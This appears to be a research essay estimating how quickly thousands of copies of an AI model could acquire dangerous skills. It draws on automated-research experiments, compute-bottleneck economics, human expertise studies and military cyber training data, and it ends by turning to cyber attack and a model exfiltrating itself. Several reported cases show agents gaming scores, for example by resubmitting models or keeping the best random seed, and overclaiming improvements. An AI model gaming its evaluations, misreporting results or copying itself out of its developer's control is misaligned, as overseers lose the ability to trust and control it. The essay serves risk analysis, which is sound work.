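If a skill takes $H$ hours of practice and a share $s$ of it consists of serial steps, then $N$ copies need

$$T = sH + \frac{(1-s)H}{N}$$

hours. Take 10,000 hours of practice, of which 5% is serial. One copy working day and night would need nearly fourteen months. A thousand copies need 500 hours for the serial part and 9.5 for everything else, or about 510 hours, which is three weeks. Thirty thousand copies still need 500 hours.

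After the first thousand copies, learning time depends almost entirely on the serial share. If that share were 1%, the same skill would take just over four days to learn, and at 20% it would take nearly three months, however many more copies were added. The 5% figure is only an illustration, and the true share must vary widely between skills. It was tiny for OpenAI Five, which fitted 45,000 years of play into 180 days. If even 5% of that play had been serial, training would have taken more than 2,000 years.

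Weight updates also have to happen one after another, so counting them is another way to estimate the training time. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) used 800 updates to train a small language model on mathematics and 200 to train another on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. If each round of attempting, marking and updating took an hour, 200 rounds would take just over eight days. If longer tasks made each round take a day, 200 rounds would take more than six months. A company that wanted to finish sooner would gain more from finding shorter exercises that teach the same skill than from buying more chips.

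### Copies that repeat each other

When copies do research, they can waste effort by fixing the same fault or running the same experiment. Economists describe this with an exponent $\lambda$, so that $N$ researchers working in parallel achieve as much as $N^\lambda$ researchers who never duplicated anything. If $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls $\lambda$ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. Davidson and Houlden's model of accelerating AI research also allows for diminishing returns to parallel labour.

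The effective number of copies depends heavily on $\lambda$. Ten thousand copies count as 631 if $\lambda$ is 0.7, 100 if it is 0.5, and 16 if it is 0.3. Tripling the number of copies to 30,000 would multiply their effective number by 2.2, 1.7 or 1.4, respectively.

The right value for copies of an AI model isn't obvious. Copies can read each other's notes within minutes and have no careers to protect, so they may coordinate better than people do. But because their weights are identical, ten thousand copies given the same problem will tend to think of the same few ideas, while as many people would have more varied hunches. This overlap seems likely to outweigh any gain from better coordination unless someone deliberately gives the copies different instructions, tools or starting points.

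Copies with identical weights also share the same blind spots, so any trick that works against one copy should work against all of them. Early in its training, OpenAI Five went for large group fights and neglected to gather resources, so it fell far behind when opponents avoided fighting. It practiced mostly against copies with the same habit, which probably gave it little experience of opponents who refused to fight. To make the system more robust, OpenAI had it play a fifth of its practice games against older versions and varied the characters in each game. OpenAI Five went on to beat the world champions, but when OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, 29 of 3,193 teams still beat it, winning 42 of 7,257 games.

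Averaging can't remove a mistake that every attempt shares. Some training methods use a critic, a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* warns that relying on an imperfect critic can point the updates in the wrong direction, and that larger batches can't put this right. Even slight similarities between attempts matter when there are thousands of them. If the errors of any two attempts have a correlation of $r$, a standard result in statistics is that $N$ attempts are worth only

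$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 attempts are worth 99, and no number of attempts is worth more than 100.

### The dispute over chips

Copies that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. When Li and colleagues quadrupled the batch size in one of their training setups without adding hardware, the chips produced attempts only 2.29 times as fast. Researchers disagree about how much a fixed number of chips would hold back a company with a practically unlimited supply of AI researchers.

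Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean accelerating progress in which AI improves AI algorithms without additional hardware. Its paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptics' case against such an explosion and tries to answer it. Sceptics argue that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, so beyond a certain point, adding researchers doesn't help without more chips to run their experiments on.

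Economists have a formula for this kind of shortage. Let $K$ be the amount of computing power, $L$ the amount of research labour, and set both at 1 for today. If the two matter equally, the pace of progress compared with today's is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

The number $\rho$ measures how easily labour can replace chips. If it is below zero, progress cannot exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$ times today's pace, even with unlimited labour. Estimates of $\rho$ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

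| $\rho$ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI, arguing for the sceptics, pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4. It concluded that bottlenecks this strong would end an intelligence explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

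Forethought replies that estimates from factories cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, so it is rash to extend them to a factor of thousands. It also argues that researchers can make better use of scarce chips by running smaller experiments, designing them more carefully and stopping them early, which has no close equivalent in a factory. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments. Forethought considers a $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0 most likely, partly because it finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. This last argument is the weakest and rests mainly on conversations with AI researchers.

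Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily chips and researchers can replace each other. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies responded by using far more chips per researcher, as expected if one can replace the other. On this reading, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and any value above 1 means that adding researchers alone could keep increasing research output without limit. But models also grew, so an experiment close in size to the best current model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that more researchers achieve nothing extra without more large experiments.

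Neither result is conclusive, because both rest on only 27 observations and, for lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. They acknowledge that this comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and that their sceptical result could be badly wrong if the number did change. Forethought gives a different reason to doubt that result. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of large experiments anyone could run has fallen considerably, yet algorithms have kept improving.

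Forethought's argument that AI researchers would become smarter and faster, as well as more numerous, applies less well to copies. Running more copies of one model adds workers, which is the effect that economists' estimates cover. Until the copies have trained a better successor, a figure nearer to the economists' range seems the safer assumption. Forethought itself gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training computation 100,000-fold within a year.

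The two sides disagree mostly about that later and much larger change. METR (2026) similarly complains that people define "recursive self-improvement" so differently that the term has caused a lot of confusion. Teaching a model one dangerous skill is a smaller task and needs much less data. In a separate article, Forethought considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job before it could automate most work, and doubts that this would stop progress from accelerating. To teach a single skill, the company would need recorded attempts at only one job.

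The range of plausible answers is also narrower for a smaller effort. If copies provided 100 times as much useful research labour as a company has today, after allowing for duplication, a year of research would take about six months under the most pessimistic row of the table, three months under the manufacturing estimate, and a little over five weeks if labour and chips were equally important but imposed no ceiling. Training runs would add time if the researchers had to wait for their results.

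## What have groups of AI agents achieved in days or weeks?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which thousands of copies spend weeks learning one skill. Existing experiments have used between one and a dozen agents for ten hours to a week, usually to improve a small language model. They are still the best available evidence on how fast agents can produce a new skill. So far, agents have done much better when a program could score every attempt.

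### Nine agents with a score to raise

At Anthropic in the spring of 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak teacher stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The earlier estimate of $22.50 per agent-hour comes from this experiment.

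In the experiment, a model with half a billion weights judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and made many mistakes. A model eight times as large had to learn the task from these flawed judgements. The score was the share of the "performance gap" that the student recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $P$ is the student's accuracy, $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's, and $P_{\text{strong}}$ is what the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that might as well have had the correct answers scores 1.

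Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 within five days.

This comparison favors the agents. Two people who work eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The agents could also invent their own methods and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some abused the unlimited scoring, for example by training the same model from many random starting points and keeping whichever version scored best.

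The agents' methods did not always work elsewhere, which is the better test. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both, the other only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The model's score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method poorly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to rely on peculiarities of the data and models the agents worked with.

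### Ten faults, two days each

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They picked ten common faults in language models, such as deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it. The agents trained models with roughly two to seven billion weights.

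An agent would read what the others had tried, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and send the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The rules forbade training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The program also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

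The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements held on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods also worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents were far from eliminating the faults. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, they closed 23% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score in one run and 29% in the other.

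For comparison, 28 researchers with published work on these faults contributed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the ten. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

The people, however, couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The results are good evidence that many quick trials beat one informed guess, but they don't show how the agents would do against researchers with the same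 chips and the same two days.

Sharing results seems to have helped the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the agents posted their results, the agents closed 17% of the sycophancy gap, down from 23%, though this was a single run. A much larger, unplanned case came in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, pooled their findings over several days and reached results that none of them had reached alone.

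The two Anthropic studies got different results from giving the copies different starting points. In the spring study, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, while a team whose members each had a different direction improved faster and finished higher. In the August study, giving each of five agents a different human idea made no difference. Those agents all began with a survey of known methods, which may have made the extra ideas less useful. The overlap between copies that limits parallel research was already visible with nine agents.

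The most striking experiment in the August study trained a much more capable model. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours they tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents were optimising for the same audit that produced the final score, so 65% is probably a little high.

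Even so, this is weaker evidence about dangerous skills than it may seem. A model that flatters its users can often work out the right answer already and only has to learn to give it. Teaching a model a skill it has never had is probably harder.

### Teaching a model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests that directly. An agent gets a base model (one with little or no post-training), one high-end chip, internet access and ten hours to make the model as good as possible at one test. The benchmark uses four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and seven tests. The agent has to find or create the training data and write all the code. If an AI judge catches the agent cheating, for example by training on the test questions, the agent gets the base model's original score.

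The human baseline is the version of each model that its developer post-trained and released. These versions average 51.1%, and the base models average 7.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reached 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% a few months later. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2% and a purpose-built system of several cooperating agents had reached 39.0%. In little more than a year, agents went from closing 6% of the gap between the base models and the released versions to closing 72%.

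The early scores overstate how much the agents taught the models. A base model often fails because it doesn't answer in the required form, and showing it a few worked examples, without any training, raises the average to 18.1%. Opus 4.6 scored only about five points higher than that. The newer agents score well above 18.1%.

Averages also hide very large differences between skills:

| Test | Base models | After ten hours with GPT-5.6 Sol | Official versions |
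|---|---|---|---|
| Calling other programs correctly | 1.5 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programming tasks | 12.8 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 8.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 7.5 | 29.2 |

In ten hours, one narrow skill went from almost nothing to better than the official version, but performance on competition mathematics barely changed. The 30% score on the science questions was only five percentage points above the 25% expected from random guessing.

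Rank and colleagues point out that the developers were building models for general use, while each agent focused on only one test. This makes the comparison unfair to the developers. But a company that set out to teach a model one dangerous skill would have the same advantage as the agents.

More time seems to close most of the remaining gap. In *Athanor* (2026), agents had 104 hours and a mixture of tasks covering mathematics, logic and multi-step actions. They raised the score of a base model with four billion weights from 16.1 to 66.9, about the same as the official version's 66.4. On separate tasks that the agents never saw, their model scored 46.7, compared with 48.0 for the official version and 8.7 for the base model. The agents' model did relatively well at multi-step actions, which made up for weaker mathematics and logic. Without the multi-step actions, it was 4.2 points behind the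 official version on the unseen tasks.

Agents seem to lose more time to poor choices of method than to faulty engineering. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts at this kind of work, averaging about four training runs and fourteen tests each. Agents reliably carried out their chosen strategy and improved on the base models in every test, so better engineering would have added little. *TrainExplorer* describes agents that settle on a familiar method and keep adjusting its details. Its system draws on a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time. With the same underlying model, this raised the average score from 31.7% to 39.0%.

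The best agents now roughly match human-built training systems, at least on a small scale. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compared eleven agents with human-built references on six tasks in building AI systems. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the reference on five tasks and roughly matched it on post-training, scoring 0.533 against the reference's 0.539. No other agent matched or beat the references on all six.

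### Six days without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions whose answers no program can check. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to pay for the model and additional money for experiments, and could delegate work to other agents. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

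They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and close to those the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were disappointing, and settled for weaker claims. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its approach after five.

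Both agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats but didn't change the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so extra copies probably wouldn't have helped them.

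Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. The newest models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. They also say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended in this sense.

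OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some indication of what agents can achieve in this time. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

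The intervention figure covers only tasks where an AI classifier could determine whether the agent had succeeded. It excludes tasks with no clear outcome, which may well need more help from people.

### Why a score makes such a difference

A score lets an agent make progress without good judgement. In the August study, agents could make about 150 attempts for each fault and learn within the hour whether each one had worked. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score. They had to decide for themselves which evidence would settle the question and when an approach had failed, and they got those decisions wrong.

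Agents misjudge their results even on tasks with a score. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. When an agent concluded that an experiment had produced an improvement, the result had beaten the previous best only 16% of the time. Later experiments still built on 91% of these supposed improvements. In a set of computer hardware design tasks, 29% of the claimed improvements were real. On a scored task, a final test on fresh data exposes such errors, but in open-ended research they may enter the conclusions undetected. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could in this way produce a convincing but mistaken case that a new model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive.

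Agents may also raise the score without gaining the skill. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. They also found that improvements from training against a single test didn't carry over to other tests, so they gave the agents three to five tests for each fault.

Slow feedback is another obstacle. Some faults and skills only appear when a model works for several days, so each measurement takes days, and running extra copies wouldn't shorten it. An agent that could run 150 trials of a half-hour method might manage only a handful of these.

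A score is also of limited use once people have found the easy improvements. The Decoder reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that people had already made 33 times faster. The models contributed little. Human contributors had spent about 16 hours on each further 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares this kind of agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. A model that has never trained on a particular skill probably has many easy improvements left, so its first gains could come much faster than this example suggests.

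Among dangerous skills, automatic scores are much more common in cyber attack than in laboratory biology.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of the loop in which better models speed up research on their successors. It uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop shows whether a gain grows or fades.

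Suppose a model that is 10% better speeds up research by 6%, and research that is 10% faster makes the next model 5% better. Multiplying the two ratios gives $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. An initial gain of 10% then leads to further gains of 3%, 0.9% and so on, for a total of about 14%. If the product were above 1, each gain would lead to a larger one, and progress would accelerate without outside help.

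Cunningham and colleagues judge from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the estimates behind the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The least certain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

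Their paper also distinguishes between narrow and broad capability. Agents might become very good at raising scores on tests of AI research while improving little at other work, and most of the results above are narrow. But narrow gains are enough for a model to learn a single dangerous skill, with or without a self-sustaining loop.

### Lasting skill, or more attempts

*PostTrainBench* and *Athanor* provide the clearest evidence of a lasting gain in skill. The agents changed a model's weights, and the model then did better on questions it hadn't trained on. In *Athanor* the gain extended to tasks that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also produced lasting changes, but mostly in how models behave, and they didn't check whether the changes survive extensive further training. In all these cases the agents trained another model, usually a small one, and were no more capable themselves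 afterwards.

Anthropic's spring study falls somewhere in between. It produced one method that worked on two new kinds of problem, but repeated attempts on one dataset contributed a good deal to the 0.97, and the trial on a large model showed no reliable gain. METR's training-speed test and the two rejected papers are evidence only of more attempts. OpenAI's figures measure how much work agents did and how often people had to step in, but don't show whether any model gained a skill as a result.

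## How long do human experts take to learn these skills?

Agents have produced measurable new skills in small models within hours or days, but people take much longer to learn almost anything difficult. According to the psychologist Anderson (1982), reasonable proficiency in any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours of learning and practice. Expertise usually takes years. But people spend much of their learning time on things that a model doesn't have to do.

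### The shape of a learning curve

People improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that one formula, the power law of practice, describes this for a very wide range of tasks. If the first attempt at a task takes time $T_1$, the $N$th attempt takes

$$T_N = T_1 N^{-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how fast the person improves. With a $\beta$ of 0.3, ten times as much practice halves the time. A task that takes 100 minutes at first takes 50 on the tenth attempt, 25 on the hundredth and about 13 on the thousandth. The first nine repetitions save 50 minutes, and the next ninety save only 25.

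Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that individual learners follow a different curve. Theirs is exponential, meaning that each attempt removes the same percentage of the gap between the learner's current time and the best possible time, $T_\infty$:

$$T_N = T_\infty + (T_1 - T_\infty)\,e^{-\alpha(N-1)}.$$

On this view, the power law comes from averaging many people's learning curves. Fast learners produce the steep start of the average curve and slow learners produce its long tail, even if no single person's curve has that shape. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) accepts this explanation.

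The choice of formula matters a good deal for forecasts. Here are two curves that agree on the first and tenth attempts, with a best possible time of five minutes for the exponential:

| Attempt | Power law (minutes) | Exponential (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 36 | 14 |
| 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 5 |

The exponential learner has almost nothing left to gain after a hundred attempts, while the power-law learner still has a long way to go.

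*Refining the Law of Practice* compared the candidate curves across many kinds of task, and a third curve, the delayed exponential, fit best in a clear majority of them. In this curve, improvement starts slowly and then speeds up. The S-shaped curve that researchers have fitted to reinforcement learning also starts slowly. So for both people and models, disappointing results in the first few days of training are weak evidence that a skill is far off.

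All these formulas describe how much faster people get at a task they can already do. They are little help in estimating how long people take to become able to do a new kind of task, and that ability is what a capability threshold usually measures.

### How much does practice explain?

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, argued that experts owe their skill mainly to "deliberate practice", meaning exercises designed to improve performance and repeated with full attention and immediate feedback. They concluded that reaching the highest level takes at least about ten years of this practice. For example, people who learned the rules of chess after the age of 11 took 11.7 years on average to become international masters. At a music academy in Berlin, the best young violinists had practised for more than 10,000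 hours by the age of 20, compared with about 4,600 hours for the least accomplished group. The popular "10,000-hour rule" comes from this study.

The main challenge came from Macnamara et al. (2014), who pooled 88 studies covering about 11,000 people in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*. They found that 12% of the difference in performance between people went along with differences in hours of practice, and later corrected this to 14%. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives corrected figures of 24% for games, 23% for music, 20% for sports, 5% for education and 1% for the professions. The professions are the closest of these fields to hacking or laboratory work, but their figure comes from only seven results and 321 people.

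Professionals need a lot of practice. If every surgeon has trained for about the same number of years, those years can't explain why some surgeons are better than others, but surgeons still need that training. Hambrick and colleagues treat it as uncontroversial that training can produce enormous gains, and mention a student who could repeat 7 random digits at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. But they argue that people need very different amounts of it. In one chess club, the players who had become masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice.

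Ericsson never accepted the result, and in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, he and Harwell (2019) objected that the meta-analysis had used a much looser definition of deliberate practice than the original. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* reports that when Ericsson and Harwell kept only studies that met stricter criteria, practice accounted for more than half of the differences in performance after a correction for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had once rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including several he had previously cited as evidence for his own theory. That complaint seems fair, and there are other reasons to distrust the larger estimates. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* points out that the effect in the violin study was well above the usual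 range for music. People may also misremember how much they practiced. In the 2014 analysis, practice explained 20% of the differences when researchers interviewed people about their past, but 5% when someone had kept a log.

Much of this dispute does not apply to copies of a model, because copies with the same weights are equally talented. The useful question is how much one learner improves with practice, and the two sides largely agree on the answer.

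### Training times for cyber operators and biologists

The best official figures on training for cyber attack come from the American armed forces. *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, examined the job of "Interactive On-Net Operator". DefenseScoop describes this job as largely associated with breaking into adversaries' systems. Training and certification take one to nearly three years and cost $220,000 to $500,000 a person.

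These recruits have already completed basic military training and the initial course for their career field, and some enlisted Air Force members have also served three years in a cyber unit. An Air Force officer who goes straight through spends about three years in training before becoming certified. A certified operator is a competent professional at the start of a career, probably well short of the world's best. So one to three years is a reasonable human benchmark for skilled cyber attack work, but too low for the most difficult attacks.

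No person has ever had to copy themselves out of a company's computers, so there is no direct human measure of how long exfiltration takes to learn. The closest human skills are those of people who break into networks and take data. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, names three critical roles: the operator, the developer who builds tools, and the analyst who studies targets. Across its roles, new arrivals may need 18 months or more before they begin work. A model acting alone would need some of the skills of all three roles, which a human team divides among specialists. But a model already running inside the company might not have to break in, so the human figure could be too high or too low.

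For biology, the usual measure is the length of scientific training. A doctorate in the biological sciences typically takes three or four years in Britain and five to seven in the United States. Many graduates then spend another two to five years as postdoctoral researchers, which brings their training to between five and twelve years after a first degree. Ericsson and colleagues cite a similar figure for 120 leading scientists of the nineteenth century, whose average age was 25 at first publication and 35 at their greatest work. Both measures are rather high for this purpose, because a doctoral student has to discover something new, which isn't required of someone repeating known work.

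Still, repeating known work in a laboratory can be hard. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the weapons proliferation researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that past state programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and the United States, depended heavily on tacit knowledge. This is practical skill that people acquire by working alongside others and can't fully put into writing. Even with money, documents and trained scientists, programmes struggled to move work from one site to another. Secrecy made this worse by keeping people from talking to and learning from each other.

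Her cases support the view that doing biology takes much more than reading about it. They are less useful for estimating how long a small group would need today. State programmes wanted weapons in large quantities, which is harder than producing a little, and suppliers now sell kits for many laboratory steps that once took practised skill. A model might also put some formerly tacit knowledge into words, which is one reason researchers have run a laboratory trial with novices.

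### What fills a year of training

People learn much less in a year of training than it seems. Ericsson and colleagues cite studies in which the benefit of practice declined after two hours a day and essentially disappeared after four. Most of these studies concerned typing and similar skills, but novelists also tend to stop writing after about four hours. A person who practises four hours a day, 250 days a year, gets 1,000 hours of good practice a year and takes ten years to reach 10,000. The need for rest may therefore explain much of Ericsson's ten-year rule.

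| Part of the training | What it involves for a person | What copies can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Courses, manuals, research papers | Skip most of it |
| Practice | About 1,000 good hours a year | Divide it |
| Feedback from a teacher or a marking program | Limited by the teacher's time | Divide it |
| Feedback from the physical world | Days or weeks for each result | Not shorten it |
| Waiting for a place or a course | Weeks to months | Skip it |
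| Rest | Most of every day | Skip it |

Copies of a model don't need rest. They also have little left to read except what is secret, very recent or otherwise missing from the training data, because the model has already trained on an enormous amount of published text.

Some of the waiting is administrative and isn't needed to learn the skill. The Army told GAO about long breaks between operator training courses and delays between a candidate's nomination and the first class.

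Biology involves waiting that no organisation can remove, because cells take time to grow. A laboratory can run a hundred cultures at once if it knows in advance which ones it wants, but not if each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

Feedback probably matters more than hours of practice. Ericsson and colleagues describe research in which the average student with a personal tutor did better than 98% of students in an ordinary class. Each copy could have the equivalent of a tutor wherever a program can mark its work and show what went wrong, but a program that only reports pass or fail would help much less.

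People learn even less from time in a job than from time in training, since at work they mostly use the methods they already know. A baseball batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, but several hundred in a practice session of the same length. In one old study, typesetters with about ten years' experience increased their output by 58% to 97% in twenty weeks once they could earn a bonus for it, so they had evidently stopped improving long before they reached their limit. "Ten years of experience" is therefore a very loose measure of how much learning a skill requires. The same is true of the AI Security Institute's levels of cyber task, which it describes in years of human experience.

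### Why human-equivalent years mislead

Dividing the human training time by the number of copies gives an implausibly short learning time. Three years of operator training contain at most about 3,000 hours of good practice, assuming 1,000 hours a year. Thirty thousand agents, as many as Anthropic was running on one platform in August 2026, would put in 3,000 hours between them in six minutes.

One reason is that models may need far more practice than people (they may be less "sample-efficient"). *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's driverless cars, which by August 2025 had logged millions of hours and were still learning to handle motorways and snow. This suggests that models need at least 10,000 times as much practice. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the teenager has already had at least sixteen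 years of practice at seeing and moving, and society expects a driverless car to be safer than a teenager. But OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play suggest a similar ratio.

The ratio makes an enormous difference to the answer:

| Hours a model needs for each human hour | Total practice for an operator's skill | Time with 30,000 agents | Time with 3,600 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 hours | 6 minutes | 50 minutes |
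| 100 | 300,000 hours | 10 hours | 3.5 days |
| 10,000 | 30 million hours | 6 weeks | 50 weeks |

The smaller group is the 12% share of agents that a company might plausibly spare for one skill. These times assume that the copies can divide all of the practice, so steps that must be done in sequence would add time. Even so, a model that learned one ten-thousandth as much from each hour of practice as a person does could get the equivalent of an operator's practice in less time than the operator's training takes.

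The ratio is probably well below 10,000 for a language model, because its training can build on a broad knowledge of programming, networks and biology, whereas OpenAI Five began with no knowledge of its game. But how much general knowledge helps seems to depend heavily on the skill, since the agents on PostTrainBench taught small models to call other programs far more easily than to do competition mathematics.

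Human training programmes also let people skip courses if they have enough experience. Between 2013 and 2018, personnel in American cyber teams made about 700 requests to do so, and the Government Accountability Office found that about 85% of the applicants were allowed to skip at least one course.

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that broad knowledge makes up for slow learning, but says it is more likely that examples only remind a model of ideas it has already seen. Its evidence was that models did badly on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a couple of examples. That evidence no longer holds, because in July 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original set. The claim about examples could still be right, since developers have had years to train models on such puzzles.

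Human-equivalent years also leave out how easily a skill can be shared and kept. A thousand people who each practise for three hours are still beginners, but if a thousand copies of a model do the same and the results go into their shared weights, every copy benefits from up to 3,000 hours of practice. The armed forces have to pay to train each operator, so training a hundred costs between $22 million and $50 million. Army officials told GAO that officers had sometimes left soon after completing the training, taking the skill with them. A company that has trained a model once can run as many skilled copies as its chips allow, and the copies keep the skill for as long as the company keeps the weights.

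## How fast could copies master cyber attack and exfiltration?

Copies of a model could probably learn cyber attack faster than any other dangerous skill. The American armed forces take one to nearly three years to train an operator, but copies could skip some of that training. The rest is mostly practice with feedback, which a company can supply in large amounts.

### Practice that copies can divide

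A program can grade most cyber exercises. It only has to check whether the player has found the hidden text in a capture-the-flag exercise, or gained control of a particular machine on a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practice attacks. Agents can therefore make thousands of attempts without a person reading any of them. Agents doing AI research made the most progress when they had a score of this kind.

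The targets are software too, so a company can give each of 30,000 agents its own copy of the same network and replace any copy an agent breaks.

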